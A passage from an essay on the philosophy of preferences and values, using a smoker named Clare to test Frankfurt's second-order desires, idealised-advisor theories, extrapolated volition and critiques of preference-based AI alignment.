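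Both examples show that a thing can be definite at one level of description and invisible at another. But an engineer decided what would count as the robot's goal, and programmers decided what would count as a file, so there is a record of the right way to look. Nobody wrote down a goal for Ruth, so we have to rely on our concept of a preference, which can guide us only as far as it is precise. It is precise enough to rule out the interpretation that Ruth longs for toothache, but not precise enough to settle whether the man with the phone prefers what he does at midnight or what he wishes the next morning that he had done.

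## Would knowing every liking amount to knowing a person's values?

Clare has smoked for twenty years. She enjoys cigarettes, especially the one after dinner, and craves them when she goes without. She buys a packet every day. She also wishes she had no desire to smoke.

Suppose the observer has a complete and precise list of everything Clare likes, wants and chooses. According to the list, she will enjoy her next cigarette, she will take it if someone offers it, and she would rather be a person who turned it down. The list doesn't show which of these facts reflects her values, meaning what she thinks is worth having or living by, and which reflects only what attracts her. A helper with the list would therefore still not know whether to bring her cigarettes or hide them.

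### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that wishes like Clare's set people apart from other animals. Many creatures want things, but he thought that only people also want to have, or be free of, particular wants. He gave the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving for a drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want to take it. Clare's wish goes further, because she wants her concern for her health, not her craving, to determine what she does. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition. He contrasted an unwilling addict, who has such a volition, with a "wanton", who feels the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that when the unwilling addict gives in, the craving moves him against his will.

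If Frankfurt was right, the observer could perhaps infer Clare's values from her second-order volitions. But Gary Watson objected a few years later that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Clare's wish to be free of the craving outranks the craving because she endorses the wish, her endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions Michael Smith's similar complaint that theories which base our reasons on our desires have no ground for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger.

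Most of us think smoking is bad for Clare, so we easily side with her wish. But a young woman who grew up in a sect that forbids music might love to sing and wish she didn't. Her attitudes have the same structure as Clare's, yet many people would side with her love of singing.

Frankfurt later suggested that the regress stops when a person is wholehearted, that is, satisfied with her wish and with no urge to revise it. This doesn't settle either case. Clare is not wholehearted, since on Friday evenings she half wants to go on smoking for ever. The singer may be wholehearted, but only because nobody has ever let her hear another view. It seems natural that she should hear one before anyone treats her wish as final.

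### A better-informed adviser

Peter Railton built a theory on that thought in 1986. His theory is about what is good for a person, but it can also serve as an account of what someone really wants. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagined Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of his own body and situation and no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's theory that is what is good for Lonnie.

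Lonnie-Plus's role as an adviser matters because a fully informed person may want different things for herself than for her actual, less informed self. A fully informed Clare would have no use for a leaflet on giving up smoking, since she already knows what is in it, but she might very much want the actual Clare to read one.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea in which a superintelligence would be given the goal of working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, illustrates the idea with a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the fridge and bring that, because you expect your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. In Yudkowsky's theory, the extrapolated person knows more facts, has considered more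 arguments, and has more self-understanding and self-control.

The theory allows people to be wrong about what they should want, and it explains why changing them wouldn't make them right. If a pill made Clare love smoking without regret, her new attitude wouldn't count in favour of cigarettes, because the extrapolation starts from her mind as it is now. But the part about self-control brings back the disagreement between Frankfurt and Watson. Arbital concedes that it raises questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts". Giving Clare more self-control already assumes that her wish should control her craving.

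### Why correct a person's wants at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies correcting people's wants, as these theories do. When we want to know the time, it makes sense to check our watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Railton and others think things are good for Clare because of what she wants. Enoch thought that correcting her wants means treating them like a watch, as a guide to what is good for her whether or not she wants it.

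Enoch granted that corrected wants give more plausible results, but he thought a theory also needs a reason for the correction. Without one, he thought, its defenders are simply adjusting it until it agrees with them. He did not think they could justify the correction by pointing out that people ordinarily try to inform themselves before deciding what is good for them. In his view, people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth to get right. He admitted that his argument is weaker against theorists who openly set out to revise how we think about value.

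The best reply seems to be Sobel's, that a want formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a want for something that doesn't exist. Someone may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. She longs for the marriage she imagines, which nobody can give her. Information ensures that a want is for the thing as it really is. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already described the ideal as a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual.

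Sobel compared this with a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They have good reasons for these steps even though they have no idea which flavour should win, and nothing but her liking makes a flavour the right one.

Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply does seem to justify giving Clare information. It justifies much less of what Yudkowsky and Railton have in mind, because Clare already knows how a cigarette tastes and has read the warnings. A perfect forecast would make her future breathlessness as vivid to her as tonight's pleasure, and that might change her mind. If it doesn't, she will know exactly what both futures are like and still want both the pleasure and the health, and information can't settle which she should give up.

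Dale Dorsey has complained that both critics and defenders of idealisation overlook how different its roles can be. In Clare's case, correcting a false picture of smoking is a different task from settling a conflict between things she wants for their own sake. Donald Hubin avoids hypothetical wants altogether. He holds that what counts is what a person actually wants for its own sake, and that information only helps them get it. This handles Lonnie's case well, since he wanted to feel better all along, but it doesn't settle Clare's conflict.

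### Could one person compare every life?

A perfect forecast may also be impossible. Sobel, who defended idealisation against Enoch in 2009, had argued in 1994 that nobody could take in all the lives open to them. The adviser would have to live those lives, because she couldn't learn what they are like from descriptions, just as Mary couldn't learn what red looks like from textbooks. But if she lived them one after another, the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what it would be like to have this one as her first.

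One could wipe the adviser's memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. She would then remember being devout and being an atheist, being shy and being bold, and would need a standard for comparing these lives. If she used the standards of one life, she would be unfair to the others. Rosati (1995), who called such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, made a similar point about character. To know a life from the inside, one needs the traits of the person who lives it, and no single person can have the traits needed for every life at once. An adviser who had them all would be so unlike Clare that it is unclear why Clare should listen to her. Sobel concluded, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things.

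The observer doesn't face quite the same problem, because it already knows how each of Clare's possible lives would feel without anyone having to live them in turn. But the theory asks what Clare would want if she knew this, so the observer's knowledge isn't enough. Clare couldn't clear away the effect of one life before considering the next, as ice-cream testers can by cleaning their palates between flavours.

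A more promising reply is that Clare doesn't need to compare every life. She only needs to compare going on smoking with giving up, and those two lives would be alike in most ways. Many former smokers have lived both. Their verdicts are good but imperfect evidence, since a person who no longer feels the craving may forget how much cigarettes meant to her. The method works less well the more the lives differ, and it may not settle whether Clare would be better off as a nun or a racing driver. A defender can accept that some lives have no ranking, just as Ruth had none for coffee and the poetry reading, but must then give up one of the attractions Rosati saw in these theories, the prospect of ranking even lives that seem impossible to compare.

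### Does reflection lead to one place?

Suppose Clare spends a year thinking about whether to keep smoking, with every relevant fact in front of her, and comes across two arguments. One is that she owes it to her older self not to trade years of health for minutes of pleasure. The other is that people who are always guarding their health never get round to living. Whichever she meets first persuades her, because it gives her an answer to the other. In either order, she ends the year knowing the same facts and having considered both arguments, but whether she gives up smoking with relief or carries on with a clear conscience depends on which argument she met first.

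Real reflection has many more steps. Clare could read twenty books in over two billion billion different orders. The observer could work out where each order would lead her, but it would then have to pick one or find a way to combine the results.

The observer can't pick the order most likely to bring her to the truth, because on these theories nothing is true about her values until the reflection has produced it. It could ask her which order she would prefer. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about smoking, and people can choose badly here too. The singer, for example, might want to read only the sect's own books. The observer could instead ask the Clare who has finished reflecting. But each finished Clare would probably approve of the path that led to her views, and so would a brainwashed Clare. This problem worries even philosophers who find idealised preferences attractive.

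Arbital's partial answer is that the extrapolation should include only arguments that pass tests Clare would endorse for telling good arguments from mere influences. This would exclude a pattern of rotating spirals that changed her mind by disrupting her brain. The article compares the result to the number of apples on a table. When we count them, we are trying to find a definite number, even though we sometimes miscount and a pill could make us miscount. Our sense of right and wrong might similarly be a rough attempt at a much more complicated calculation, which a superintelligence could carry out better than we can.

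The comparison works only if Clare's mind already determines a single calculation. Two people who count the same apples and get different totals can find the mistake, because they agree on what counting is. But the two Clares who disagree about smoking may have made no mistake that either would recognise. If the tests for good arguments are the ones Clare "would endorse", we also need to know how much reflection she would do first, and what kind.

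Defenders can hope that all reasonable paths of reflection eventually meet, but nobody knows whether they do. A safer reply is that much is settled even if they don't, just as some people are clearly tall although "tall" has no sharp boundary. Perhaps the paths divide over the cigarette after dinner, but none of them ends with Clare wanting to smoke beside her asthmatic daughter's bed. If so, smoking there would be a mistake by any standard she could reach.

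So the observer can compute what Clare would want after any fully described procedure, and each result is a fact about her. But "what Clare would want if she were informed" leaves someone to choose whether she reflects alone or with friends, and whether she decides while calm or while craving a cigarette. These choices are partly value judgements, like the normative assumptions behind Armstrong and Mindermann's planners. Some are hardly controversial, such as the rule against brainwashing. Preferring the calm Clare is more contentious than it looks, because a calm person may underrate a pleasure she isn't currently missing.

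### Options nobody has a concept of

Clare knows what cigarettes are, but Conitzer (2025) argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would have options that no human has ever thought of and that fit human concepts badly. Nobody can give an example, because anyone who described such an option would have thought of it. He therefore imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and tells the story through the humans' memoirs.

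In one memoir, the humans do only what ants can recognise as helpful, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to develop a treatment, because no ant could understand one. In another memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would probably like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time would pass slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. The Council's members disagree about this. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaning, because ants that could understand space travel would have to be very different from ants.

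His doubt is a problem for Sobel's defence of idealisation, which relied on the claim that wants are for things as they really are. The observer knows what Clare would say if someone described one of these options to her, but her answer would be about whatever she took the words to mean. To give her a want for the option itself, the observer would have to expand her mind until she understood it. Her wants might then be a poor guide to the values she has now.

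Many new options are only new ways of getting something familiar. A medieval patient had no concept of a modern anaesthetic but would have understood an offer to sleep through the surgery. Ants know nothing about fungicide, but a living colony suits them better than a dead one. Existing likings can guide the observer in such cases, but not when an option offers a new kind of good. The Council could instead give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but Conitzer points out that it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants. He also considers the possibility that humans could understand anything important with enough help, but sees no reason to be confident of that, since physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century of work.

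### Are values a kind of preference?

So far we have looked for Clare's values among her preferences, or among those she would have in better conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this approach. The paper criticises the common practice of training AI systems to satisfy human preferences, but its argument starts with people. A preference puts one option above another and leaves out the reason. Values such as health, honesty and beauty are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing and evaluate it at the same time. On the paper's view, values come first, and people build their preferences out of them and other reasons.

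Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Clare first evaluates the cigarette separately by each of her values. It does well on pleasure and companionship and badly on health and independence. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the situation. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking. The weighing may fail, for example when someone must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom. They may know exactly how each country does by each of their values and still be unable to say which is better.

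Reasons matter because we can use them to predict how a preference will carry over to new cases. Suppose Clare wants to give up smoking for her health, and Ben wants to give up because he hates depending on anything. If a company invents a harmless cigarette that is just as addictive, Clare may well take it and Ben won't. A machine that had recorded only that both of them wanted to stop smoking couldn't have predicted this difference.

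The observer could, because its list already includes what Clare and Ben would choose if someone invented such a cigarette. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a person's preferences might be represented as a huge list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe. They object that the list would take up far too much space and give little guidance in new situations. This is a serious problem for engineers, but the observer has unlimited space, and hardly any situation is new to it apart from Conitzer's cases. For the observer, the argument shows only that even a complete ranking leaves out what Clare sees in each option. The observer could learn that from her thoughts, but not from the ranking.

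Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way to tell wants from mistakes. They would treat many apparent errors as sensible shortcuts by a mind with limited time and memory, and give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. Like Lewis, they try to make sense of people as rational. They acknowledge that part of the method's appeal is normative. It also brings back idealised preferences in a milder form, since it links what people prefer to how they would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed.

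Later writers have asked which values deserve to guide a machine. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a distinction between thin and thick models of values that Edelman and colleagues drew in 2025. In a thin model, almost anything a person favours counts as a value, which may include the products of manipulation, addiction or unequal power. A thick model counts something as a value only if there is some justification for treating it as one. This would probably rule out Clare's craving, though perhaps not her enjoyment of the cigarette after dinner. Using a thick model also requires a view about what counts as a justification, and neither a list of her likings nor a list of her reasons includes one.

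Clare may not yet have decided how much her health matters to her compared with her pleasures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count acts of will, such as committing to a career, among a person's reasons. If she throws away her last packet in March and stands by that decision, she may be deciding then what she values more, rather than discovering what she had valued all along. In that case, the observer would have known in January that she would do this, but it would have been mistaken to tell her then that she already valued her health more, because she had not yet decided.
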